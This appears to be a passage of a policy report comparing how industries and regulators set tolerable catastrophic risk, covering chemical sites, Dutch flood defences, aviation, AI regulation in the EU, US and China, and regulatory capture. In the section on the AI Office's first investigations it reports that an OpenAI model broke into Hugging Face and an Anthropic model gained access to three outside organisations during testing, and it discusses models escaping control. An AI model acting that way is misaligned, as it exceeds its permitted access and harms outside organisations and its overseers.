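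The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later turned this local compromise into a national benchmark. In 2001, after a public consultation, it declared a single site intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was above 1 in 5,000. The Canvey figure, which covered a whole cluster of sites, was 1 in 5,000 for 500 deaths. According to HSE, government advisers had assumed in 1991 that an accident with a tenth of the deaths could be ten times as likely. On that assumption, the Canvey figure is equivalent to 1 in 500 for 50 deaths, or 1 in 5,000 for each of ten installations. HSE also allowed for better technology, so it may not have reached its 2001 figure in exactly this way.

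Local councils decide what developers may build near a chemical site. HSE's *About land use planning* describes the agency's role as giving advice, which councils weigh against the needs of industry and the community. Under criteria it adopted in 1989, HSE treated the risk to new housing as negligible below 1 in a million a year and substantial above 10 in a million. This was the risk of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, enough to cause almost everyone severe distress and kill some frail people.

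HSE considered these cases one at a time. By 1992 it had assessed more than 5,000 in 15 years, and it acknowledged that each added very little to the national risk but that together they could add a lot. AI developers that assess only the marginal risk of each new model likewise overlook the combined risk.

At the Buncefield fuel depot, a mistaken assumption about the worst possible accident mattered more than any limit on risk. The council had to consult HSE about new buildings within a set distance of the depot. HSE cut that distance from 250 metres to 190 in 1996 and to 185 in 2001, assuming that the worst event was a fire in a pool of spilled fuel. In 2005 a cloud of fuel vapour exploded instead, and HSE then planned to extend the distance at large petrol depots to 400 metres. None of these changes came from a new view of how much risk people should tolerate.

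### Chemical sites in the Netherlands

The Dutch government stated its limits more firmly. The country had little room to keep factories away from homes. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* (Oostendorp, Lemkowitz and colleagues, 2016) traces the interest in measuring risk to serious incidents in the 1970s and the growth of the chemical industry. In 1989 the government sent parliament a policy paper with limits on two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a person living at a particular spot will die in an accident at the site. The limit for new homes was 1 in a million. Group risk is the chance that a single accident will kill many people.

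The Dutch limit on individual risk became legally binding in 2004, four years after a fireworks accident devastated part of Enschede. Voogd (2004) writes in *Disaster Prevention in Urban Environments* that the accident tested the country's prevention policy. The government set the limit by decree, so parliament, which had seen the figure, did not enact it.

The Dutch weakened their limit on group risk, which is a better measure of a catastrophe than individual risk. At first no site could exceed the limit, and an accident that killed ten times as many people had to be a hundred times less likely. British advisers had required it to be only ten times less likely, so the Dutch were placing much more weight on avoiding large disasters. According to *Recommendations on land use*, the strict limit "caused problems" and the government turned it into a guideline. If a plan exceeded the guideline,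 the authorities had to discuss it with residents and the fire brigade and record their reasons for going ahead. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, by van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, likewise describes a fixed limit for individual risk but only a duty to justify changes in group risk.

Dutch officials also found that a legal limit needs a standard test. When consultants used different software to assess the same risks, their results differed so much that the government required everyone to use one program and one manual. A regulator could also require a standard test for AI developers, which now use their own. A shared method makes results comparable, but if it omits a kind of accident, as HSE's did at Buncefield, every assessment will omit it too.

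### Flood defences

On 1 February 1953 a storm in the North Sea broke dikes in 67 places in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Officials had known for years that the dikes were too low. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) recounts that in 1939 a government engineer, Pieter Wemelsfelder, used tide records to show that extreme water levels were much more likely than people had assumed. An official committee then chose to design for a level that the sea would exceed once in 300 years, and found in 1942 that most dikes in the northern delta were unreliable. A secret government document of 1946 listed almost 60 kilometres of substandard dike in the province of Zeeland. Before the disaster, no statute obliged anyone to meet the committee's standard.

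Seventeen days after the flood, the responsible minister appointed the Delta Committee to recommend how safe the country should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as an economic problem in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). He proposed raising a dike until any further height would cost more than the damage it prevented.

In a simplified version of his model, raising the dike costs c per metre, and the yearly probability of a flood, p, falls exponentially with height at a rate a. A flood destroys property worth V, and r is the interest rate used to discount future losses. Extra height then prevents losses worth apV/r per metre. The cheapest height is the one at which this equals c, so the best flood probability is:

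p = rc/(aV)

Under this formula, if the property behind the dike doubles in value, the tolerable probability of a flood halves. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* notes that the approach counts only floods in which water comes over the top of a dike, although dikes can also fail in other ways.

V, the value of what a flood would destroy, was the hardest input to choose. Statisticians valued the goods in central Holland at 24 billion guilders, but van Dantzig refused on ethical grounds to put a price on human life. He proposed doubling the economic value to cover losses that money could not measure, and called a factor of two "certainly not too high". His analysis pointed to a flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year.

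The committee chose 1 in 10,000 for the most populous part of the coast. According to Voorendt, this figure came from several considerations, although later summaries often credit it to van Dantzig's cost-benefit analysis. The committee started from the 1953 water level, 3.85 metres above the Dutch reference level, and added 1.15 metres because the storm could have been worse. It estimated that the sea would exceed the resulting level of 5 metres about once in 10,000 years. That frequency fitted its view that a 1% chance of dying in a flood over a lifetime was reasonable. The committee rejected van Dantzig's doubling of the losses, and finally checked that the country could afford the work, which would cost about 0.5% of national expenditure.

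Van Dantzig's 1 in 125,000 is the probability of a disastrous flood, while the committee's 1 in 10,000 is the probability of a high water level, so the two are not directly comparable. The committee assumed that a disastrous flood was 12.5 times less likely than the high water level, since a dike might hold even when the water rose above its design level. On that assumption, the committee's standard works out to exactly 1 in 125,000 for a disastrous flood. They may therefore have disagreed less about how much risk to tolerate than about how well dikes would hold. Van Dantzig still warned that the committee would one day regret such a low standard.

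#### From working practice to statute

Both houses of the Dutch parliament approved the Delta Act in 1958. It authorised engineers to close off estuaries and strengthen dikes but contained no safety level, so the government's engineers continued to use the committee's figure only as a working practice. Ministers sent parliament a bill with legal standards in 1989 and took almost five years to answer parliament's questions.

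High rivers made the bill more urgent. The Meuse flooded thousands of houses in 1993, and in 1995 the authorities evacuated 200,000 people because river dikes might fail. The Flood Defence Act of December 1995 divided the protected land into 53 areas and set a standard for each. Defences along the coast of central Holland had to withstand water levels expected once in 10,000 years, and those along the upper rivers had to withstand levels expected once in 1,250 years. This is the clearest case of a legislature enacting numerical tolerances for a catastrophe, although expert committees had proposed the main figures.

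The river standard shows that the public does not always want less risk. In 1956 the minister favoured a standard of 1 in 3,000 for the Rhine, but meeting it meant destroying buildings that stood on the dikes. In the town of Brakel, engineers wanted to remove 140 houses and the historic town hall. Residents and environmental groups protested, and students squatted in two dike houses. In 1977 a committee told to consider landscape, nature and culture recommended a weaker standard of 1 in 1,250, and the lower house agreed to its plan the next year. Another committee kept that standard in the early 1990s, even though its consultants thought it too low on economic grounds. Many of the people who resisted higher dikes lived behind them, so they were accepting a risk to themselves in return for something they valued, whereas an AI developer can accept a risk on behalf of strangers.

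The Netherlands next revised its flood standards without a flood to prompt it. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, published by the government's economic research bureau, Eijgenraam and Morks (2006) argued that the statutory standards rested on an incomplete and incorrect way of weighing damage against the cost of prevention. The Delta Programme, the government's flood planning programme, later proposed replacements. Its *Aren't the safety requirements in the Netherlands absurdly stringent* explains that more people and wealth had moved behind the dikes since 1953, and that the government decided to adopt the proposal.

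The new standards took effect in 2017, and Dutch Water Sector gives 2050 as the deadline for meeting them. They limit the probability that a defence fails, whereas the old ones specified a water level it must withstand. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* describes three calculations for each area. The first caps an individual's risk of death at 1 in 100,000 a year, the second considers floods that kill many people, and the third compares costs and benefits. The strictest result applies. For example, if a flood would kill 1 in 100 residents after allowing for evacuation, the cap on individual risk limits the defences' chance of failure to 1 in 1,000 a year. If the cost-benefit calculation gives 1 in 3,000 a year, that stricter limit applies.

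### Aircraft

Aviation regulators expect any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, derives the figure from the safety record of existing aircraft:

1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Problems with aircraft systems, such as the controls or the electrical supply, caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
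3. An aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident. If they share the allowance equally, each may occur once in a billion hours.

As a calculation, this is 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

The third step has the weakest basis. Nobody could tell whether a new aircraft met the overall target until someone analysed all its systems together, so the regulators assumed "arbitrarily" that there were 100 conditions. This lets engineers check each condition separately. But if an aircraft has 300 conditions, each can meet its limit while the total risk is three times the target.

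Accounts also differ on whether the figure was meant to improve safety. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from four accidents per million hours, which gives four per 10 million for systems, and explains the target of one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement. The European guidance treats the target as a way to keep new aircraft from being worse than old ones. Either way, the regulators started from the risk passengers already faced and did not ask them whether it was low enough.

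British regulators developed this kind of reasoning in the 1960s to decide how reliable an automatic landing system must be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the one-in-a-billion figure into its guidance in 1982. Engineers from manufacturers have worked with regulators on later versions, and industry bodies write many of the detailed standards that companies use to show compliance. These engineers know how aircraft fail, but their employers pay for any stricter requirement.

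The binding American rule requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The number is in guidance, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* explains how to calculate the probabilities. The agency amended the rule in August 2024 after publishing a proposal and answering comments (Federal Register, 2024), and did not need a vote in Congress. The FAA can therefore update its rule for new technology more easily than the Dutch parliament can amend a statute, but the public has less control over the result.

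As with reactor accidents, such failures are too rare to measure directly, so engineers estimate their likelihood from the failure rates of parts, which they can test. Software is harder to treat this way, so aviation standards require companies to document and check every stage of its development. Levy and Perl write that nobody has attributed an airliner crash to a failure in software certified under the main standard. That record excludes crashes in which the software worked as specified but the specification was dangerous, as with the Boeing 737 MAX.

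### Who proposed, approved and revised the figures

| Case | Proposed by | Approved by | Open to revision by | Did an accident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British chemical sites | Expert committee, then HSE | HSE, after consultation | HSE | Yes, Flixborough |
| Dutch chemical sites | Government | Government, by decree | Government | Yes, incidents in the 1970s |
| Dutch flood defences, 1995 | Expert committees | Parliament | Parliament | Yes, the 1953 flood |
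| Aircraft | Regulators and industry engineers | Regulators | Regulators | No single accident |

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of safety rules across industries, Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies usually define acceptable risk and that limits often come only after a conspicuous accident. They cite US federal dams, for which Congress passed a safety act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Chemical sites fit this pattern, but Dutch flood defences and aviation are exceptions. The Dutch legislature put its flood limits into law itself, and aviation regulators based theirs on a general accident rate.

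Accidents made politicians act but did not supply the figures for tolerable risk. Dutch engineers had calculated the flood danger 14 years before the 1953 flood, and British inspectors had recognised the danger from chemical plants seven years before the Flixborough explosion. Warnings about AI could go unheeded in the same way. The 2017 revision of the Dutch flood standards is more encouraging, because critics could dispute a published standard and its method without waiting for a fatal flood.

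Aviation's method would be hard to copy for AI because it starts from a long record of accidents. Van Dantzig's method can work without past disasters, but it needs a value for everything a disaster would destroy and an estimate of how much risk each extra precaution removes. He could estimate that reduction in risk from tide records, but AI developers have little data on how much their safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

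The Dutch parliament also had an easier task than a legislature would have with AI. Flood protection was already a public duty, so parliament mainly had to decide how much public money to spend, and no company could gain an advantage over its rivals by building a lower dike. The sea changed slowly enough for the standards to last 22 years. An AI law would have to restrain companies that profit from taking risks, and some of its tests could be out of date within months.

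## Regulatory agencies as the body that decides

In nuclear power, chemicals and aviation, a specialised agency either chose the tolerable level of risk or did much of the work that went into choosing it. Behrens and Özcan add that companies in these industries usually have to prove to the agency that they meet that level. No agency in the European Union, the United States or China appears to have published a tolerance for catastrophic AI risk, although the EU's agency can now act against a model it considers too dangerous.

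### From a general statute to a rule

A legislature usually gives an agency a broad goal, such as safety, and leaves it to work out what the goal requires. The agency gathers evidence, publishes a draft rule, takes comments, issues a final rule with written reasons and revises it later. Taking comments brings in facts that officials lack and lets people object before the decision. Courts and critics can then check the agency's reasons.

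The EU's AI Act of 2024 instructed the European Commission to write rules on investigating AI developers. The Commission invited comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). On 20 July it adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), with a preamble explaining the main provisions. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

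That took five months, even though the rules were procedural and probably less contentious than a limit on the risk of mass deaths. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be critically dangerous. An agency that needs months to write a rule can't write one for each model. It has to either set a standard that will suit future models or judge models case by case.

### Fixing a level or approving a company's proposal

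An agency that sets the tolerance for catastrophic AI risk applies the same limit to every company. Food regulators do this with pesticide residues, and a grower can't propose a higher limit for its own crop.

Other agencies ask each company to show that its plan is safe enough. NOPSEMA's *Control Measures and Performance Standards* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, tells operators to demonstrate that their precautions reduce the risk from each hazard to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator proposes the precautions and therefore how much risk will remain. The regulator then decides whether to accept the operator's case.

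With a fixed level, the agency treats companies equally and the public knows what risk it is bearing, but the agency needs a reliable way to measure that risk. With case-by-case approval, the agency can draw on the company's knowledge and demand more of a company that could easily do more. However, two companies may end up with different tolerances, and outsiders may never learn either one. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, a guidance document on robots and autonomous systems, notes that some regulators have very clear criteria for accepting the remaining risk, while others may need a more ad hoc justification.

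An agency can both set a maximum level of risk and make operators justify any risk below it that they haven't removed, as British nuclear regulators do.

### The European Union lets developers propose

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. It doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice that shows developers one way to comply. They spent nine months on its safety chapter and received several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other experts.

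Measure 4.1 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers acceptable risk. A developer that signs the code has to:

1. define tiers for each major systemic risk, based on what models can do, with at least one tier that its model has not reached;
2. describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable;
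3. justify why this method keeps the risks acceptable;
4. add a safety margin for errors.

The tiers must be measurable, but developers choose where to set them and what safeguards each one requires. In a hypothetical case, two companies have models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. One releases its model once its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and the other waits until they stop 99%. Both can measure their results and give reasons for their choice, but the code contains no figure for deciding which is right, even though the first company lets through five times as many dangerous requests.

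The code requires developers to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may express the result in words such as "moderate" or "critical" rather than as a probability. They must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence their decision to go ahead, but they may answer that nobody does.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, compared several developers' 2025 frameworks with the code. Elon Musk's company xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty test. The institute objected that xAI had not tied these figures to any particular threat. Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

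The drafters settled one question about marginal risk themselves. The code exempts a developer from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it also means that one company can lower the security the code requires of others by publishing a powerful model.

### What the AI Office can do about lax criteria

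Besides justifying each release to the AI Office, signatories must give it an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework. They don't need the office's approval, so the office has to intervene if it thinks a company's criteria are too lax.

Since August 2026 the Commission, which includes the AI Office, has had powers under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act, as well as the power to take interim measures under the implementing regulation.

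| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check compliance | Obtain documents and answers |
| Evaluate a model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model, with as much access as the developer's own staff |
| Order interim measures | In urgent cases, when there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach | Keep a model off the market, for example |
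| Request corrective measures | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Require safeguards, restrict sales, or have the model withdrawn or recalled |
| Impose a fine | After an intentional or negligent breach | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission's power to evaluate models is unusually strong. It can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and for access to the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for them.

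Even so, the Commission can't reject a company's criteria just because it would have chosen stricter ones. Its power to request corrective measures covers Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but not Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. To require stronger safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict or recall a model without meeting that condition, but it would still have to show that doing so was necessary and appropriate.

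The Commission can also apply pressure through fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for corrective measures, so these requests are more than advice. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

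Many disputes may end in a bargain instead. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to settlements in competition law. The Commission could obtain a stricter tolerance this way without stating one of its own, and the public might not learn what level the two sides agreed on.

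The Commission may also write common rules itself if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, according to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu. Those rules could perhaps include a maximum level of risk. But the Commission judged the code adequate in 2025, so it would have to reverse that judgment.

Developers don't have to sign the code, though Christoph notes that those who refuse, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

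### The first investigations

The AI Office's first inquiries concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

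Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings against either company.

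The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubted that the Act covers them. If the experts are right, developers alone decide how much risk to take in the laboratory. A model that escapes from a test can do damage without going on sale, so the exemption would put much of the risk from loss of control outside the Act.

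The inquiries are about how the companies contain and test their models. Even a large fine would not show whether the Commission is willing to overrule a developer's view of acceptable risk.

### The United States relies on agreements and executive orders

No US federal agency licenses frontier models. In November 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) still described two measures as proposals that might struggle to become law: giving independent evaluators access to frontier developers, and requiring developers to assess models before using them to build their successors.

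The main federal body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test the models and suggest improvements, but the agreements were voluntary and gave it no power to block a release. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

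Presidents can act without a new law, but their decisions may not last. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The executive branch can also pressure a company for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, and this pressure doesn't always make companies more cautious. In early 2026 the Defense Department punished Anthropic for being too restrictive, labelling it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction against some of the government's measures.

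In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. The Constitution, the courts and the need for a statutory basis do limit this power, but mostly after the government has acted. The EU's procedure is slower, but companies know in advance what the Commission must show and when they can reply. American developers have no comparable standard for catastrophic risk to meet or challenge.

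### China sets numbers for content

Chinese regulators set numerical limits, but mainly on the content models generate. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees the process, which works much like licensing.

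China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for AI models in February 2024. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The main dangers the committee listed included political content, discrimination and privacy violations.

A Chinese regulator has more control over a public launch than the AI Office, because the company needs the regulator's consent. But the interim measures don't cover research that a company keeps in-house, and a pass rate for answers isn't a limit on the probability of a disaster. A national framework on AI safety, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no acceptable probability. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework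 from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### The case for agencies

An agency has permanent staff who can follow a technology for years and learn from their mistakes. A public inquiry or a citizens' assembly disbands after it reports, and legislators have many other subjects to cover.

Agencies can also review information that a company can't publish, such as instructions for getting around its safeguards or a test that reveals how to build a weapon, because officials can be bound to keep it confidential. An agency that receives reports from every developer is also well placed to add up their risks, which no single developer can do. Under the code, each developer is asked to assess the overall risk from its own model, so the AI Office would have to calculate the combined risk itself.

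An agency can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. AI can change a lot in two years, so the emergency updates could matter more than they expected.

### Can an agency understand the models?

The AI Office has few staff for this work. Before its new powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The code's drafters wanted 100 people in that unit. They assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to 5 to 15 developers, so a unit of 40 would have roughly three to eight people for each. But they also warned that hundreds of models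 might soon exceed the computing threshold at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. They believed nobody at the office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development.

Lorica expects government agencies in general to struggle to hire enough experts. Its solution is to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and speeding up recruitment. Britain's success suggests that pay and hiring rules, both of which a government can change, are a large part of the problem.

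The Commission has also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and in October it held a special meeting about models escaping control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Most members work in academia, so they can supplement the office's staff but not replace them.

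An agency needs fewer experts than a developer because judging whether a test is sound and the safeguards work takes fewer people than building the model. But an agency that can't recognize a company's poor argument will get little use from its power to object.

### Does an agency depend too much on companies?

Most of what an agency knows about a model comes from the company that built it. A developer can shape what the agency learns without lying, by choosing which tests to run and how to present the results. The AI Office faced a mild version of this problem when it found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient.

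The best remedy for an agency's reliance on developers for information is the power to inspect models directly, because officials can then run their own tests. They still need to know that a model exists and have a reason to examine it. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which could help with both. An agency that relies on an industry for information and recruits may also start to share its outlook, which is one route to regulatory capture.

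### Who gave the agency the right to choose?

The objection about values is harder to answer. If Commission officials decided that a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe was tolerable, they would be making a value judgement for about 450 million people who did not elect them.

Defenders of agencies can reply that the officials would act under a law passed by elected representatives, who can amend it. The European Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission. Unlike a developer's executives, the officials don't earn more when a model goes on sale. These are good reasons to prefer an agency to a company, but voters still have only some indirect control. That control is weakest when the law doesn't specify how much risk is too much, because nobody can then point to an instruction the agency has disobeyed.

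The objection is much weaker against an agency that writes tests, judges models and enforces a level that somebody else has chosen. It also does not justify the EU's current arrangement. Parliament and the member states' governments did not set the level in the AI Act, and the drafters of the code left the choice to developers, who have a weaker mandate than the Commission.

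## Regulatory capture

Even officials who don't profit from the sale of a risky model can end up serving the industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as a process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

### A test for capture

People often allege capture on thin evidence. Historians have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law regulating American railways. Olney expected the commission that enforced the law to "take the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, which doesn't show what the commission did.

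They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, precisely enough that someone could prove the claim wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Showing regulatory capture takes more than showing that an industry had a motive or that it gained. An industry can also gain because regulators make mistakes or because good rules happen to help companies. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict test will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common.

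The first step is the hardest, because people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring policy against the statutes that elected politicians have passed. That works poorly for catastrophic AI risk, because no statute sets a tolerable level of it.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if not. They expect most capture to be weak, which is a reason to try repairing a captured regulator before abolishing it. Capture can produce too much regulation or too little. An industry may want rules that keep out newcomers, or want an agency to stop enforcing existing rules.

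Industries can gain influence by spending money, for example on campaign contributions or gifts to officials. They can also offer officials jobs or supply the information an agency relies on. After years of working with an industry, officials may come to see problems as it does without noticing the change.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Until Congress split it in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as make it safe. In 1956 its expert committee on reactor safety said there was too little information to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

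In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that the commission discourage a type of reactor containment he considered unsafe. Joseph Hendrie, a senior regulator there, found the idea attractive but replied that reversing existing policy "could well be the end of nuclear power".

Hendrie's reply suggests that the regulators shared the industry's outlook, but it is weak evidence that the industry caused this. Congress had told the commission to promote nuclear power, and in the 1950s the government was keener on reactors than many electricity companies were. The case therefore meets the second part of the test better than the third. The law required only "adequate protection", and the commission was lenient in deciding what that meant rather than loosening a formal limit.

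### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil then spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased offshore sites and collected the government's share of the proceeds.

The best-known scandal in this case involved a unit that collected payments and had no part in regulating safety, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. Officials had taken gifts from oil companies, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan, 2014) describes this as, at first glance, perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. The payments unit was in a division run from Colorado, but a later inquiry found fraternising at an office in Louisiana too.

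The agency's reliance on industry standards is better evidence of capture. A national commission that investigated the spill found that the government had based its safety rules on those of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. According to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*, the commission thought almost any company could meet these standards and called the industry "an initial impediment" to reforms the agency proposed in the early 1990s. The agency and the institute had been discussing safety management plans since then, but the government made them compulsory only after the spill.

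Congress, like the oil industry, wanted more drilling. In 1995 it waived some payments to encourage drilling in deep water, before companies had the technology to do it safely. Carrigan counts 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation involving the agency from 1982 to 1995, but only one in the next 14 years. Public opinion also shifted. In polls, people favored protecting the environment over economic growth by almost four to one in 1990, but favored growth by 15 points in early 2010. If the public interest is whatever voters and their representatives repeatedly ask for, the agency may not have strayed very far from it.

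The danger could grow without the agency weakening its rules. As companies moved into deeper water, the increased risks "were not matched by greater, more sophisticated oversight", according to the national commission (quoted in Grossman, 2011). AI regulators could make the same mistake by keeping a test unchanged while models become more capable.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's owner. The main regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and retired ministry officials sometimes took jobs with electricity companies.

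The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulator did not order TEPCO to prevent this. The regulator had also asked companies to check their plants against stricter earthquake guidelines issued in 2006, but TEPCO had not finished five years later. The companies had lobbied together against requirements that might make them easier to sue or force them to shut plants, and their greater expertise let them dominate the regulator.

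This case meets the test more clearly than the American nuclear and drilling cases, because the commission identified the danger, the regulator's failure to act and the companies' efforts to prevent action. The written rules were partly at fault, because they exempted designers from planning for a long loss of power. The government had tightened its earthquake guidelines, however, and the failure there was in applying them.

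### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its work certifying aircraft, and it had delegated much of the MCAS work to Boeing.

Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would react to a fault in its MCAS software within seconds, so it classed the fault in normal flight as "major" instead of catastrophic. FAA guidance allows a major failure once in 100,000 flight-hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion. The FAA did not change its limit for catastrophic failures, but the classification let Boeing meet a limit 10,000 times looser.

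The evidence that Boeing acted deliberately is unusually strong. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airlines' pilots would need. But deceiving an agency is different from capturing it, since the officials might have acted differently if they had known the truth. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions, which looks more like capture.

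None of these regulators openly raised a numerical limit on risk, so a strict tolerance for AI would not by itself protect against capture.

### Accusations of capture in AI

The conditions for capture are present in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

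Early evidence comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They described several channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
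| Steering which issues policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The prestige of companies and their staff | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures show how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how much influence companies gained through it. With only 17 interviews, small differences mean little. The study also didn't trace any particular policy change back to a company's lobbying, so it identifies plausible routes to capture without showing that capture has happened.

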